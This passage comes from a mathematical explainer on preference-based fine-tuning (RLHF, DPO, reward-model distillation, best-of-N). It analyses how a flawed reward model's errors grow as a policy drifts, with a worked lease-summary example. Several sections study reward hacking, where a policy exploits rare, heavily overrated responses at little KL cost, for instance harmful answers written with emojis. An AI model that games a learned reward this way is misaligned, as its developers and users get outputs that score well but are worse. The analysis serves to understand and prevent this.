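An earlier analysis seems to show that DPO copes well when the true reward is out of reach. Nika, Mandal and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization*, consider reward models that are linear in some features, and a true reward that differs from the best linear one by at most ε. Their bound on the true reward lost by RLHF includes a term of 2ε that more data can't remove. For DPO, the corresponding term is the smaller of 2ε and a multiple of

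β × KL(best policy in the class ‖ optimal policy).

The bound also contains a term proportional to d/(βn), where d is the number of policy features, and another proportional to β. If the developer lowers β in proportion to 1/√n as the data grow, all of these terms shrink towards zero, provided the KL divergences stay bounded.

Nika and colleagues differ from Gopalan and colleagues mainly in what they assume the policy can represent. They assume that the policy class contains the optimal policy under the KL penalty, so only the reward model is too small. Shi and colleagues also find that DPO does better in this case. Nika and colleagues let β fall, while the other two analyses hold it fixed. They also measure the true reward without subtracting the KL penalty, so a vanishing β does not hurt performance by their measure.

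The assumption about the policy class is essential. In the three-response example, DPO sets θ to 1/β when all the comparisons are between the first and third responses. At β = 0.1, the policy writes the first response more than 99.99% of the time and earns an average reward of 2. A policy with a large negative θ would almost always write the second response and earn nearly 3, so lowering β does not close the gap. Requiring the divergence to stay bounded is also a strong condition. As β falls, the optimal policy concentrates on the best response, and its divergence from a limited policy class can grow as fast as 1/β, in which case the product of β and the divergence would not shrink.

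### Copying the reward model's margins

If the aim is to bring the implicit reward closer to an external one, the developer can train for that directly. Reward-model distillation, which Fisch and colleagues analyse, replaces the winner-and-loser label with the reward model's margin:

distillation loss = average of [(h(y₁) − h(y₂)) − (r̂(y₁) − r̂(y₂))]².

The responses y₁ and y₂ need no human label. The developer can compute all the external rewards once, before training begins, and the reward model can be smaller or larger than the policy.

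This loss has its minimum at a finite margin. For the single lease comparison, the minimum is where the implicit margin equals the external margin of 0.8 and the policy gives A a probability of 0.62. If y₁ and y₂ are drawn independently from the same distribution, the average loss is exactly 2D² on that distribution, so distillation directly minimises disagreement. Fisch and colleagues prove that, with sufficiently diverse pairs, distillation has the same solution as RLHF with that reward model.

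Distillation doesn't correct the reward model's error M, because r̂ − r* doesn't contain the policy's implicit reward. In the example with three lease summaries, the policy began with D = 0.08, M = 0.39 and a reward gap of 0.45. Perfect distillation brings D to zero, leaving a reward gap equal to M. The policy now writes response c, which has the wrong notice period, 34% of the time instead of 40%, still far above the optimal 10%. M falls slightly, to 0.38, only because c is rarer in the samples. Measured on the reference policy's responses, M is 0.24 both before and after distillation.

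Distillation can't represent rewards outside the policy class either. In the example with one weight, training on equal numbers of all three pairs sets βθ to −0.5, and the best response becomes the most likely. Training only on the first and third responses still sets βθ to 1 and reverses the preference, even if the reward model is perfect. Distillation's advantage over DPO is that the developer can add the missing pairs without asking more raters.

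#### Training against a family of reward models

Fisch and colleagues also propose a pessimistic version to guard against errors in a single reward model. It uses a family of reward models that are all reasonably consistent with the preference data, and looks for the policy with the largest worst-case improvement across the family. They show that this amounts to adding another KL penalty to the distillation loss.

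Suppose the family contains the original model, which scores c at 1, and the better one, which scores it at 0.3. Improvement here means the gain in average reward over the reference policy. The optimal policy for the original model improves by 0.28 under that model but by only 0.11 under the better one, where the KL penalty of 0.15 exceeds the gain. The optimal policy for the better model improves by 0.12 under the original model and 0.11 under the better one, with a penalty of 0.06. This policy has the best worst case of any policy, and it writes c only 11% of the time.

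If the family includes the true reward, up to a constant, the true improvement is at least as large as the worst-case improvement across the family. If every member overrates c, as can happen when they were all trained on the same raters' preferences, the guarantee fails and the policy will still favour c. In the experiments, distillation and its pessimistic version performed about as well as DPO on unbiased preference data and considerably better on biased data, especially the pessimistic version.

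#### Learning from rating differences

*Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information* takes a related approach and uses ratings of the two responses, so that the policy learns how much better the winner is as well as which response won. To see why this helps, treat the difference g between two ratings as the true margin plus normally distributed noise with standard deviation s. Combining it with a single preference label gives the loss

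−log σ(m) + (m − g)² / (2s²).

The first term still falls as m grows, but the second eventually rises faster than the first falls, so even an imprecise rating stops the margin from growing without bound. With g = 1, the minimum is at a margin of 1.06 for more precise ratings (s = 0.5), 1.23 for s = 1, and about 2.0 for poor ratings (s = 3).

Ratings have to be in the right units for this to work. A one-point difference on a five-point scale doesn't necessarily mean that 73% of raters would prefer the higher-rated response, so the developer has to use comparisons to estimate the conversion. Any systematic mistake in the ratings also carries over into the implicit reward, just as a reward model's mistakes do under distillation.

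## What policy drift does to the bound

An analyst can compute the disagreement D on a policy's current responses, but has to infer the reward-model error M from older responses that people judged. How much this loosens the bound depends on how far the policy has moved since then and on where the reward model makes its mistakes.

### Carrying the error to new responses

The error is e = r̂ − r*, μ is the distribution on which people judged the reward model, and w(y) = π(y)/μ(y) is the density ratio of the current policy π to μ. Weighting each response by w turns an average under μ into an average under π.

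The variance of e is its average squared distance from its own mean, and the average squared distance from any other number is at least as large. Taking the old mean m_μ as that other number gives

variance under π ≤ E_π[(e − m_μ)²] = E_μ[w (e − m_μ)²] ≤ (largest w) × (variance under μ).

The spread therefore grows by at most a factor of the square root of the largest density ratio, so this square root is a safe choice for the drift factor κ. Kim and colleagues use the same steps to bound how much the variance of a policy's features can grow.

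The mean error also moves. Because w − 1 averages zero under μ,

E_π[e] − E_μ[e] = E_μ[(w − 1)(e − m_μ)].

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the size of this shift is at most M × √χ², where M is the old spread and χ² = E_μ[(w − 1)²] is the chi-squared divergence. Because the shift is the same for every response to a prompt, it doesn't change the reward gap, but it does affect how much of a reported improvement is real.

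In the example with three lease summaries, the density ratios are 0.5 for a, 1 for b and 4 for c, the response with the wrong notice period. The chi-squared divergence is 0.6 × 0.25 + 0.1 × 9 = 1.05. The error's spread rises from 0.24 to 0.39, within the limit of 0.48. The mean error rises from 0.08 to 0.32. According to the reward model, the average reward rises by 0.30, but 0.24 of that is extra error, so the true improvement is 0.06.

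Two other measures of drift give similar bounds if the errors are bounded. If e never lies further than B from its old mean, and TV is the total variation distance (the share of probability that has moved), then

variance under π ≤ M² + TV × B²,

and the mean shifts by at most TV times the range of e. Pinsker's inequality, TV ≤ √(KL/2), turns both into bounds in terms of the KL divergence. The table gives all the bounds for the example, where B is 0.72 and the range is 0.8.

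| Measure of drift | Value | Limit on the shift in mean error (actual 0.24) | Limit on the new spread (actual 0.39) | Condition on the errors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Largest density ratio | 4 | 0.42 | 0.48 | Finite variance |
| Chi-squared divergence | 1.05 | 0.25 | 0.46 | Finite variance for the mean, finite fourth moment for the spread |
| Total variation distance | 0.30 | 0.24 | 0.46 | Bounded |
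| KL divergence | 0.35 | 0.33 | 0.52 | Bounded |

Total variation distance never exceeds 1, so bounds based on it cannot grow without limit as the policy moves. But these bounds also depend on B, a worst-case error that nobody can measure.

### Large implicit rewards as a warning

If people judged responses from the reference policy, the implicit reward h already contains the density ratio:

w(y) = exp(h(y)/β), and κ = exp(largest h/(2β)).

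The policy therefore writes a response with a large implicit reward much more often than the reference policy did, and the reward model's performance on old responses is a poor guide to its performance on this one. For c, h/β is 1.39, so the probability ratio is 4. A log ratio of 20 makes κ equal to e¹⁰, or about 22,000. A 200-token response reaches that log ratio if the log probability of its tokens rises by only 0.1 on average. If other models wrote the judged responses, the analyst also needs those models' probabilities.

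The KL divergence is the average of log w under the policy, so the largest log ratio is at least as big, and κ is at least exp(KL/2). The chi-squared factor has the same lower bound, apart from a negligible correction, because KL ≤ log(1 + χ²). At a KL divergence of 20, both factors are therefore at least about 22,000. Ackermann and colleagues plot summarisation runs out to KL divergences of several tens, where both factors are too large to be useful.

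Estimating the factors from samples is also unreliable. The largest ratio in a sample is only a lower limit on the true maximum. The chi-squared divergence equals the average of w under the policy, minus 1, and a few rare responses can dominate that average. The four samples c, a, c and b give an estimate of 1.38 instead of 1.05.

#### Coverage

A large density ratio does not always mean a large increase in error. If the reward model's only fault were overrating response a by 0.8, the error's spread would fall from 0.39 under the reference policy to 0.37 under the trained one. The bound includes the factor κ because the errors could be concentrated on the responses whose probability has risen most.

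The coverage of π by μ, a more refined measure, is the smallest number C such that, for every error function in some class, the variance under π is at most C times the variance under μ. If the class contains every function, C is at least about the largest density ratio for a rare response. Kim and colleagues consider functions that are linear in a fixed set of features, and note that C can then be much smaller than the largest ratio. Using this smaller C requires knowing that the reward model's errors are linear in those features, which nobody has shown for a large network.

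Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024) prove in *The Importance of Online Data* that offline methods such as DPO need global coverage, which means the data must cover every policy that training might consider. Online RLHF needs only partial coverage, of the policies within a certain KL divergence of the reference policy. This is because online RLHF computes its KL penalty on fresh samples, so it penalises a policy that starts to generate unfamiliar text. The DPO loss has no such penalty for text outside the dataset.

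### When a small KL divergence hides large errors

A KL penalty is supposed to keep the policy where the reward model is accurate. Whether it does so depends on how common extreme errors are. For any u > 0, a standard inequality due to Donsker and Varadhan states that

u × (shift in mean error) ≤ KL + log E_μ[exp(u(e − m_μ))].

If the errors are normally distributed, the last term is u²M²/2, and choosing the best u bounds the shift by M√(2 KL). At a KL divergence of 20, this bound is 6.3 times the old spread. Applying the same argument to squared errors shows that the spread grows by a factor of less than 7. These limits are thousands of times smaller than 22,000, entirely because we assumed normally distributed errors.

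Errors are heavy-tailed if large ones are common enough to make the exponential average infinite for every positive u. The inequality then gives no bound. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that no other argument can bound the mean error using KL divergence alone, because for any heavy-tailed distribution, some other distribution has an arbitrarily large mean and an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the first.

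Suppose that under the reference policy an error exceeds t with probability 1/t³, for every t of at least 1. These errors have a mean of 1.5 and a standard deviation of 0.87. A new policy behaves like the reference policy, except that for one fixed t, with probability 1/t it picks from the responses whose error exceeds t.

| Threshold t | Share of responses picked for extreme error | Rise in mean error | KL divergence | Chi-squared divergence |
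| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 1% | 1.49 | 0.082 | 100 |
| 10,000 | 0.01% | 1.50 | 0.0017 | 10,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0001% | 1.50 | 0.000027 | 1,000,000 |

The policy earns 1.5 more external reward by making extreme errors slightly more common, while the KL penalty approaches zero. Raising t further while keeping the KL divergence small would allow gains of any size. Kwa and colleagues extend the result to language models, where the penalty applies to each token. They can do this because the reward depends only on the finished text. If the true reward is light-tailed, it barely improves under these policies.

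Errors on a finite set of texts can't be strictly heavy-tailed, but they can look heavy-tailed over the range that the policy can reach, which is what matters here. Kwa and colleagues scored 16,000 responses from Llama 7B-chat with Starling 7B-alpha, a public reward model, and the scores were roughly normally distributed. Scores for random token sequences looked normal with a smaller reward model but were ambiguous with Starling. They also searched for token sequences with unusually high scores. A policy that produced the highest-scoring sequence 1% of the time would gain less than 0.03 in average reward, at a KL divergence of 13.

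This is good evidence that a policy would gain little by exploiting extreme scores in that model. It is weaker evidence about the errors, because Kwa and colleagues observed the scores but not the true rewards, and 16,000 samples are too few to reveal a fault that occurs once in a million responses. They also prove that if the errors and the true reward are independent and both light-tailed, and the true reward has no upper limit, the optimal policy's true reward grows without limit as β approaches zero. They think real errors probably violate the independence assumption. The lease example certainly violates it, because its only error is on one particular response.

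#### Penalising the chi-squared divergence

The policies in the table have tiny KL divergences but enormous chi-squared divergences. A limit on the chi-squared divergence would exclude them, since the mean error can't shift by more than M√χ² as long as the variance is finite. It follows that

true improvement ≥ improvement in external reward − M√χ².

In the lease example, this guarantees an improvement of 0.30 − 0.25 = 0.05, close to the actual 0.06. Laidlaw and colleagues (2024) derive this kind of guarantee from the correlation between the external and true rewards under the reference policy. They apply the chi-squared penalty to the situations a policy reaches, because penalizing its individual actions can be ineffective.

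The penalty also changes which policy is optimal. With a penalty of c × χ² in place of the KL penalty, the optimal density ratio is

w(y) = 1 + (r(y) − λ)/(2c),

where λ makes the probabilities sum to one and negative values become zero. The ratio now grows linearly with the reward instead of exponentially. In the lease example, the optimal policy for the flawed reward model under the usual KL penalty writes c 34% of the time and gains 0.09 in true reward. A policy with a chi-squared penalty and the same gain in external reward writes c 29% of the time and gains 0.13.

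χPO, a variant of DPO that Audrey Huang and colleagues introduced in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (2024), uses both penalties. It replaces log w in the implicit reward with w + log w. The authors prove a guarantee that requires the data to cover only the policy one wants to match, instead of every policy. An analyst who computes the disagreement for a χPO policy has to use the new formula, because β log w is no longer the reward for which the policy is optimal.

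The extra protection severely restricts training. Keeping the chi-squared divergence below 1 also keeps the KL divergence below log 2, or 0.69 nats, whereas ordinary runs reach tens of nats. The guarantee also requires a reliable estimate of M, which is hard to get from a sample when the tail is heavy.

### Low training error with high regret

More accurate reward models don't remove the problem of drift unless their errors become extremely small. Lukas (2025), a co-author of *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, summarises its analysis of when a small average error on the training data guarantees a good policy. Regret here means the shortfall from the best policy's true reward, divided by the difference in true reward between the best and worst policies.

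If the training data give every possible response some probability, a small enough error guarantees low regret. But the permitted error is proportional to the probability of the rarest response, and the paper shows that this limit can't be relaxed by more than a factor of √2. A long text can easily have a probability of e⁻¹⁰⁰, so the guarantee has no practical use for language models.

Conversely, suppose some bad policy writes only responses that make up less than a share ε of the training data. A reward model can then overrate exactly those responses, making the bad policy optimal, while keeping its average error below ε. Lukas gives the example of a chatbot that refuses harmful requests in ordinary English, but whose reward model was trained on almost no harmful answers with a cat emoji in place of every space. If there are at least 1/ε such styles, with no responses in common, no training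 data can give every style more than a share ε.

A penalty for leaving the reference policy makes this failure harder to produce, but the paper proves that it remains possible at any fixed penalty strength if the bad responses are rare enough. The table uses the lease example to show why. It gives the amount by which the reward model has to overrate c for the optimal policy at β = 0.5 to write c half the time, for three probabilities of c under the reference policy. The reference probability of response a stays at 0.60.

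| Probability of c under the reference policy | Overrating of c | Average error on reference responses | Spread of error on reference responses | Spread of error on the new policy's responses |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 0.11 | 0.34 | 0.56 |
| 0.001 | 3.5 | 0.0035 | 0.11 | 1.76 |
| 0.000001 | 7.0 | 0.000007 | 0.007 | 3.48 |

As c becomes rarer, the required overrating grows only logarithmically, while its contribution to the average error shrinks almost in proportion to c's probability. In the last row, the reward model looks nearly perfect on old responses.

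These are worst-case results, and Lukas stresses that they don't show how often ordinary training produces such a reward model. A network that has learned to penalise harmful answers in English may well also penalise them when they contain emojis. But a low error on the training distribution does not establish that the network generalises this way.

### Moving the reference and moving the data

Many developers train in rounds, sampling new responses from the latest policy each time. The distribution of training responses and the reference policy in the KL penalty can both change between rounds, and these changes affect the bound in quite different ways.

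New responses bring the training data closer to what the policy now writes. A new reference policy changes the goal. Kim and colleagues show this for REBEL, a method that fits the policy's log ratio to reward differences and uses the previous policy as the reference. If each round succeeds perfectly, it multiplies the probabilities by exp(r̂/β) again, so after K rounds the policy is proportional to

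π_ref × exp(K r̂/β).

The effect is the same as dividing β by K. In the lease example with the flawed reward model, c has a probability of 34% after one round, 86% after three and 98% after five. If every round used the original reference policy, the probability would stay at 34%.

The moving reference can also mislead an analyst. After three rounds, the implicit reward measured against the original reference policy is 3r̂, and its disagreement with r̂ on reference responses is 0.67. Measured against the previous policy, the implicit reward is r̂ and the disagreement is zero, but this comparison covers only the third round.

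Kim and colleagues propose two remedies. One keeps the original reference policy. The other lets the reference move but first subtracts the policy's existing implicit reward from the external reward. With squared loss and a full subtraction, the two are equivalent.

In experiments with an 8B Llama model, REBEL's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 peaked at 43.8% in the third round and fell to 42.9% by the fifth. The version with subtraction rose throughout, to 44.1%. This fits the prediction, but the decline is less than one point, and the researchers subtracted only a small part of the implicit reward. New data had a much clearer benefit. REBEL reached 42.9% after five rounds with fresh responses, while a version that reused the original responses reached 33.9% after five passes through them.

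### A recursive bound for on-policy distillation

The theorem of Kim and colleagues for on-policy distillation follows the error from round to round. Let q_k be a limit on the average absolute error of the implicit reward after round k, divided by β and taken over the optimal policy's responses. The recursion is

q_(k+1) = the larger of 2ε_RM and ξ × C(q_k).

Here ε_RM is the reward model's error under the optimal policy, in the same units, and C(q) is the worst coverage of the optimal policy by any policy whose error is at most q. The number ξ is roughly inversely proportional to the number of responses per round. As the policy improves, its samples cover the optimal policy better, which makes the next round more effective.

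In an invented example, the coverage function is C(q) = e^q, the starting limit is 4, and 2ε_RM = 0.2. If ξ = 0.05, the limit falls from 4 to 2.73, then to 0.77, then to 0.2, where it stays. Halving the number of responses per round raises ξ to 0.1. The next limit is then 5.5, which is larger than the first, so the theorem guarantees nothing. The coverage function therefore determines the smallest number of responses per round for which the theorem is useful.

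Fresh sampling has a similar advantage when a policy learns directly from preferences. For on-policy DPO, Kim and colleagues prove that it separates the number of comparisons needed to overcome poor coverage from the number needed for precision. With a coverage of 10,000, a parameter range of R = 5 and a target error of 0.1, their formulas imply that on-policy DPO needs about 39,000 comparisons and offline DPO needs a million, ignoring constants and logarithms. This assumes that every round has new labels that follow the true reward. If a reward model supplies the labels, the policy converges to the reward model's preferences.

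The distillation theorem makes two further assumptions. First, the policy class must be able to represent both the optimal policy and the reward model exactly, so that each round can fit its batch with no error. Kim and colleagues note that the rate would be slower if the class could not represent the reward model. This is a serious restriction, because limited policy classes are one of the main reasons implicit and external rewards differ. Second, coverage must improve smoothly as the average error falls. Kim and colleagues prove this only for policies that are linear in fixed features. They have to assume it for general policies, because the average error can be small even when the density ratio on one rare response is huge.

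The floor uses the reward model's error under the optimal policy. In the lease example, the spread of that error is 0.24 under the optimal policy, but 0.38 on the responses of a policy that has converged to the reward model. Users see the converged policy's responses, while the theorem controls the spread under the optimal policy.

#### Drift in longer tasks

Distillation can also use another language model as a teacher. *SOD* (2026) examines this for small models that call external tools while they reason. On-policy distillation assumes that the teacher remains reliable in every context the student reaches. In text-only reasoning, the mismatch between the two changes gradually, but a wrong tool result inserts a block of unfamiliar text all at once. The paper proves that the resulting jump in the KL divergence between student and teacher grows at least in proportion to the length of that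 block, and that consecutive tool errors compound it. Averaging drift over complete responses could hide such a jump.

The size of each correction matters too. In *Projected Distillation* (2026), a policy learns from correct answers that stay close to its own attempts. The drift term in the paper's bound is proportional to the number of edits. The bound is informative when corrections change a few tokens, but a full rewrite makes the drift term larger than the greatest possible loss. The term remains even when the policy fits its targets perfectly.

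### Reweighting old comparisons

Ackermann and colleagues try to update the reward model without new labels. They multiply each old comparison's loss by

(π(y_w)/π_ref(y_w)) × (π(y_l)/π_ref(y_l)),

so that the average loss matches what it would be on the current policy's responses. In the lease example, comparisons of c with b get a weight of 4 and comparisons of a with b get 0.5. The method then trains the policy against the new reward model, with the latest policy as the reference for the KL penalty, and repeats.

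The weights matter because the reward model can't represent the true reward exactly, so its best fit depends on which policy generated the responses. If it could, minimizing the unweighted loss would eventually recover the true reward, provided that the old data included every kind of response.

Weighting the comparisons multiplies both terms of the bound on the excess loss by W, the largest weight. A W of 4 raises the sampling term for 100,000 comparisons from 0.043 to about 0.17. If two responses each have a log ratio of 20, their joint weight is e⁴⁰, which makes the bound too large to be useful. By a common rule of thumb, n reweighted single responses are equivalent to about n/(1 + χ²) ordinary ones, and n reweighted pairs to about n/(1 + χ²)². In the lease example, 1,000 reweighted pairs are equivalent to only about 240 ordinary ones.

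Ackermann and colleagues avoid such extreme weights in their language-model experiments by raising each weight to the power 0.001. A weight of e⁴⁰ then becomes 1.04, which almost removes the theorem's correction, so the new reward model minimises nearly the same loss as the old one.

The method still improved the policies. A 1B Pythia model trained with PPO on summarisation beat the reference summaries 62.9% of the time, according to a stronger reward model. Its win rate rose to 71.4% with two stages of the new method and 73.6% with three, averaged over three seeds.

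| Training method | Win rate |
| --- | --- |
| PPO | 59.6% |
| PPO with the value network and optimiser reset | 60.0% |
| PPO with a new KL reference and the old reward model | 67.5% |
| Full method, two stages | 68.6% |
| Full method, three stages | 71.7% |

Moving the KL reference accounts for 7.9 of the 9 points gained by the two-stage method. Ackermann and colleagues also tried a weaker KL penalty in ordinary PPO, which helped less than their method. These results support training in stages with a moving reference, but they provide little evidence about whether reweighting reduces the reward model's error on new responses.

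### Feeding the policy's hidden states to the reward model

The Real-Time Aligned Reward Model (R2M) of Huang and colleagues uses a small attention module to combine the policy's hidden representations of a response with the reward model's own. After each policy update, the method treats the highest- and lowest-scoring responses to each prompt as winner and loser, and retrains only the attention module and the final scoring layer.

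The accompanying theorem compares two upper bounds on the average absolute error. Both contain the same drift term, a constant L times the total variation distance. The ordinary reward model's bound adds a constant C, while R2M's adds C√(1 − γ), where γ is the average cosine similarity between the combined representation and an ideal one. So even if the theorem holds, the hidden states reduce only the second term and leave the drift term unchanged. Nobody can observe the ideal representation, so γ can't be measured. A smaller upper bound also doesn't prove that a model's error is smaller.

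In the drift term, L measures how quickly the reward changes between similar responses, but a total variation bound depends on the whole range of the errors. L limits that range only if there is also a limit on how different two responses can be.

The experimental results are better than the theory. Huang and colleagues added R2M to RLOO, a reinforcement-learning algorithm that compares each response's score with the average of the others. An 8B Llama policy's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 28.4% to 34.5%. Retraining only the scoring layer, without hidden states, gave 31.0%, and replacing the hidden states with random noise gave 25.4%. Adding the untrained module lowered the reward model's accuracy on UltraFeedback test comparisons from 72.3% to 69.2%, but it then rose to 78.6%.

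The hidden states therefore seem to carry useful information. But the UltraFeedback comparisons are a fixed test set, so the accuracy figures don't measure the error on the current policy's responses. The self-generated labels are also a risk. In the lease example, the reward model gives c the highest score, so R2M would label c as the winner and train the reward model to prefer it even more.

### Judging some fresh responses

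A developer can remove most of the difficulty by adding new labels, without replacing all the old ones. Suppose a share s of the judged responses comes from the current policy and the rest from older ones. Every response then has a probability of at least s × π(y) in the judged set, so the largest density ratio is at most 1/s and κ is at most 1/√s. With 10% fresh responses, κ is at most 3.2, however far the policy has moved. Kim and colleagues do the same in a training method that draws half of each batch from the current policy. The bound requires the error's spread on the whole mixture, and a small fresh sample can still miss rare faults.

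For some tasks, fresh labels take almost no effort to get. In *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026), the reward is a model's estimated probability that an answer is correct, and an answer key records which answers are correct. The researchers could therefore check the reward on all 25,600 answers that a small Qwen model wrote during each training run. Over 100 steps, the average reward stayed 0.04 to 0.06 below the true accuracy.

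The average error of that reward did not grow as the policy changed, although a density-ratio bound would have allowed it to. Errors in opposite directions can cancel, so a stable average doesn't guarantee a stable spread. But on the same samples, the reward also had a 95.6% chance of scoring a random correct answer above a random incorrect one. Few open-ended tasks have an answer key, so for lease summaries the developer would still have to pay people to read the new responses.

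## From a reward gap to lost true reward

The bounds so far limit G, the spread of the difference between the implicit and true rewards. A developer usually cares more about how much true reward the policy loses. An exact formula relates this loss to G, but it requires more information than G alone.

### The exact formula

Write J(π) for a policy's average true reward minus β times its KL divergence from the reference policy, and π* for the policy that maximises J. The derivation of the optimal policy showed that J(π) equals a constant minus β KL(π ‖ π*). The constant is J(π*), so

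regularised regret = J(π*) − J(π) = β KL(π ‖ π*).

*Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* (2026) states this identity as a lemma. It holds for any policy, however the developer trained it.

To bring in the implicit reward, let g = r* − h. The reference policy is π exp(−h/β), by the definition of h, and the optimal policy is proportional to π_ref exp(r*/β). Combining the two gives

π*(y) = π(y) exp(g(y)/β) / E[exp(g/β)],

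where the expectation runs over the learned policy's own responses. Putting this into the KL divergence gives

regularised regret = β log E[exp((g − E[g])/β)].

Adding a constant to g does not change the regret, so the arbitrary constant in the reward drops out again. If g is the same for every response, the regret is zero.

When g varies little compared with β, we can expand the exponential and the logarithm. The first-order terms cancel, leaving

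regularised regret ≈ G² / (2β).

Halving a small gap therefore cuts the regret to about a quarter. For larger gaps, Hoeffding's lemma, a standard inequality for bounded quantities, shows that the regret is at most B²/(8β), where B is the difference between the largest and smallest values of g.

In the example with three lease summaries, g is 0.35 for the vague summary a, 0.50 for the accurate summary b and −0.49 for c, which has the wrong notice period. At β = 0.5, the exact regret is 0.167. The small-gap formula gives 0.205, and the upper bound from the range of g is 0.247.

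G alone can't bound the regret. Suppose g is zero except on one response, which the policy writes once in a million samples and whose true reward exceeds its implicit reward by 10. G is only 0.01, and the small-gap formula gives a regret of 0.0001, but the exact regret is 3.09 because the optimal policy would write that response 99.8% of the time. If the implicit reward exceeded the true reward by 10 instead, G would be the same but the regret would be about 0.00001, because the policy writes the response so rarely that avoiding it would gain little.

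An analyst can convert G into a limit on regret by also assuming that g never exceeds its average by more than some amount q. A standard argument, the one behind Bennett's inequality, then gives

regularised regret ≤ β log(1 + G² × (exp(q/β) − 1 − q/β) / q²).

In the lease example, q is 0.44 and the limit is 0.22. Replacing G with its upper bound D + M, which is 0.47, raises the limit to 0.24. For the one-in-a-million response, q is 10 and the formula gives 3.09, which is the exact regret.

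### A better policy with a worse score

The trained lease policy earns an average true reward of 0.23, compared with 0.17 for the reference policy. But its regularised score J is only 0.057, while the reference policy's is 0.17. The trained policy scores lower because its KL divergence of 0.35 brings a penalty of 0.173 at β = 0.5, nearly three times the 0.06 it gained in true reward.

| Policy | Average true reward | KL penalty | Regularised score |
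| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reference | 0.170 | 0 | 0.170 |
| Trained | 0.230 | 0.173 | 0.057 |
| Optimal for the true reward | 0.280 | 0.056 | 0.224 |

Only 0.05 of the trained policy's regret comes from lower true reward. The other 0.117 comes from extra penalty, mostly for making c four times as likely. A policy with the same KL divergence that shifted probability towards the best responses would have earned 0.36.

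Whether the extra penalty is a real loss depends on why the developer imposed it. If r* captured everything people want from a response, moving away from the reference policy would do no harm in itself, and users would be better off with the trained policy. But developers impose the penalty partly because they distrust the reward model and partly to preserve abilities that the reward model doesn't score. The regret is a fair measure of harm only to the extent that β weights those concerns correctly, so it makes sense to report the average true reward as well.

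### The cost of optimising a flawed reward

A policy that is exactly optimal for the external reward has no disagreement, so its regret comes entirely from the reward model's error. For the flawed lease model at β = 0.5, this regret is 0.114. Monteiro Paes and colleagues instead study the loss in average true reward, without the penalty.

Their formula follows from the density ratio. Let w* and ŵ be the density ratios to the reference policy of the policies that are optimal for r* and r̂. The average true reward under either policy is the reference policy's average of r* times the ratio. Since each ratio averages 1, the gain over the reference policy is the covariance of r* with that ratio. Subtracting one gain from the other gives

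loss in true reward = Cov(r*, w* − ŵ),

with the covariance taken over the reference policy's responses. The ratio ŵ is proportional to w* × exp((r̂ − r*)/β), so the reward model's error enters through an exponential.

Monteiro Paes and colleagues conclude that the effect of the error grows exponentially as the penalty shrinks. This is true of the density ratios, but the loss in true reward can't exceed the range of the true reward. The table gives the average true reward in the lease example.

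| β | Policy optimal for r* | Policy optimal for r̂ | Loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.223 | 0.221 | 0.003 |
| 0.5 | 0.280 | 0.258 | 0.022 |
| 0.25 | 0.379 | 0.266 | 0.113 |
| 0.1 | 0.489 | 0.206 | 0.283 |

The loss rises steeply at first, then levels off towards 0.3, the difference in true reward between b and c. The loss can also be negative. If r̂ were exactly twice r*, the policy optimal for r̂ at β = 0.5 would earn a true reward of 0.38, compared with 0.28 for the policy optimal for r*, because doubling the rewards shifts the policy further towards responses with higher true reward. The regularised regret of the policy optimal for r̂ would still be positive, at 0.047.

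Their accompanying bound limits the absolute size of the loss to

(W/β) × (spread of r*) × (root-mean-square error of r̂),

with the last two factors measured on the reference policy's responses. W is the largest density ratio that arises as one gradually turns r* into r̂. If both rewards lie between −R and R, W is at most exp(2R/β). It is also at most 1 divided by the reference probability of the rarest response.

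In the lease example with R = 1, these two limits on W are 55 and 10. The smaller one gives a bound of 1.1 on the loss, even though true rewards differ by at most 0.5. The actual W of 3.4 gives a bound of 0.39, still far above the real loss of 0.022. At β = 0.1, exp(2R/β) is about 485 million, and for long texts the limit from the rarest response is even larger. The 1/√n rate for averaged reward models has the same constant.

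The exact formula is more useful than the bound because it needs samples only from the reference policy. A developer with human scores for enough responses from that policy could estimate the true reward of the policy optimal for r̂ at several values of β before training anything. Monteiro Paes and colleagues tested the estimator on a model's rewards and found that about 1,000 responses per prompt were usually enough. Small values of β require more because a few high-scoring responses then dominate the average.

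The estimate describes perfect optimisation, which ordinary training may not achieve. On a safety task, the largest possible gain in the model's reward over the KL range examined was 2.76. Drawing many responses and keeping the highest-scoring one achieved 2.72. The best runs with two reinforcement-learning algorithms, PPO and GRPO, reached 2.08 and 2.12.

### Soft best-of-N sampling

Best-of-N sampling can also improve responses without training. The developer samples N responses from the reference policy and returns the one with the highest r̂. The soft version picks response i with probability proportional to exp(r̂(y_i)/β). It approaches the policy optimal for r̂ as N grows, and becomes ordinary best-of-N as β falls to zero. Both versions are at most N times as likely as the reference policy to produce any given response, so the drift factor κ is at most √N.

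The regret bound in *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues, 2025) uses a stricter comparison, with a policy that always writes the response of highest true reward. It subtracts no KL penalty. For rewards between 0 and R, the regret is at most

√ε × (√C_r̂ + √C_r*) + 2R √(½ log(1 + (C_r̂ − 1)/N)) + β log C_r*.

C_r* is 1 divided by the reference probability of the truly best responses, and C_r̂ is the same quantity for the responses that the reward model scores highest. The error term is ε = β log E[exp((r̂ − r*)²/β)], with the expectation over reference responses. It is close to the mean squared error when β is large and rises to the largest squared error as β approaches zero. Smoothing therefore makes the first term smaller and the last one larger.

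In the lease example, unlimited samples remove the middle term. At β = 0.5, the bound for soft best-of-N is 2.3 and the actual regret is 0.24. Ordinary best-of-N always returns c, so its regret is 0.30, and its bound is 4.0. Both bounds exceed 0.5, the largest possible regret, but the method with the lower bound does have the lower regret. The coverage terms are far larger for long texts. If the reference policy generates the best response with probability e⁻¹⁰⁰, √C_r* is e⁵⁰.

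Aminian and colleagues also tested the method with a 1B OLMo model on prompts designed to elicit harmful answers, using a language model as the judge. With a weak reward model, the judge's scores fell at large N, and smoothing reduced the decline. Their theory makes this result plausible, but a developer can't use the bound to choose β, because the choice depends on the unknown error.

### Errors of equal size and unequal harm

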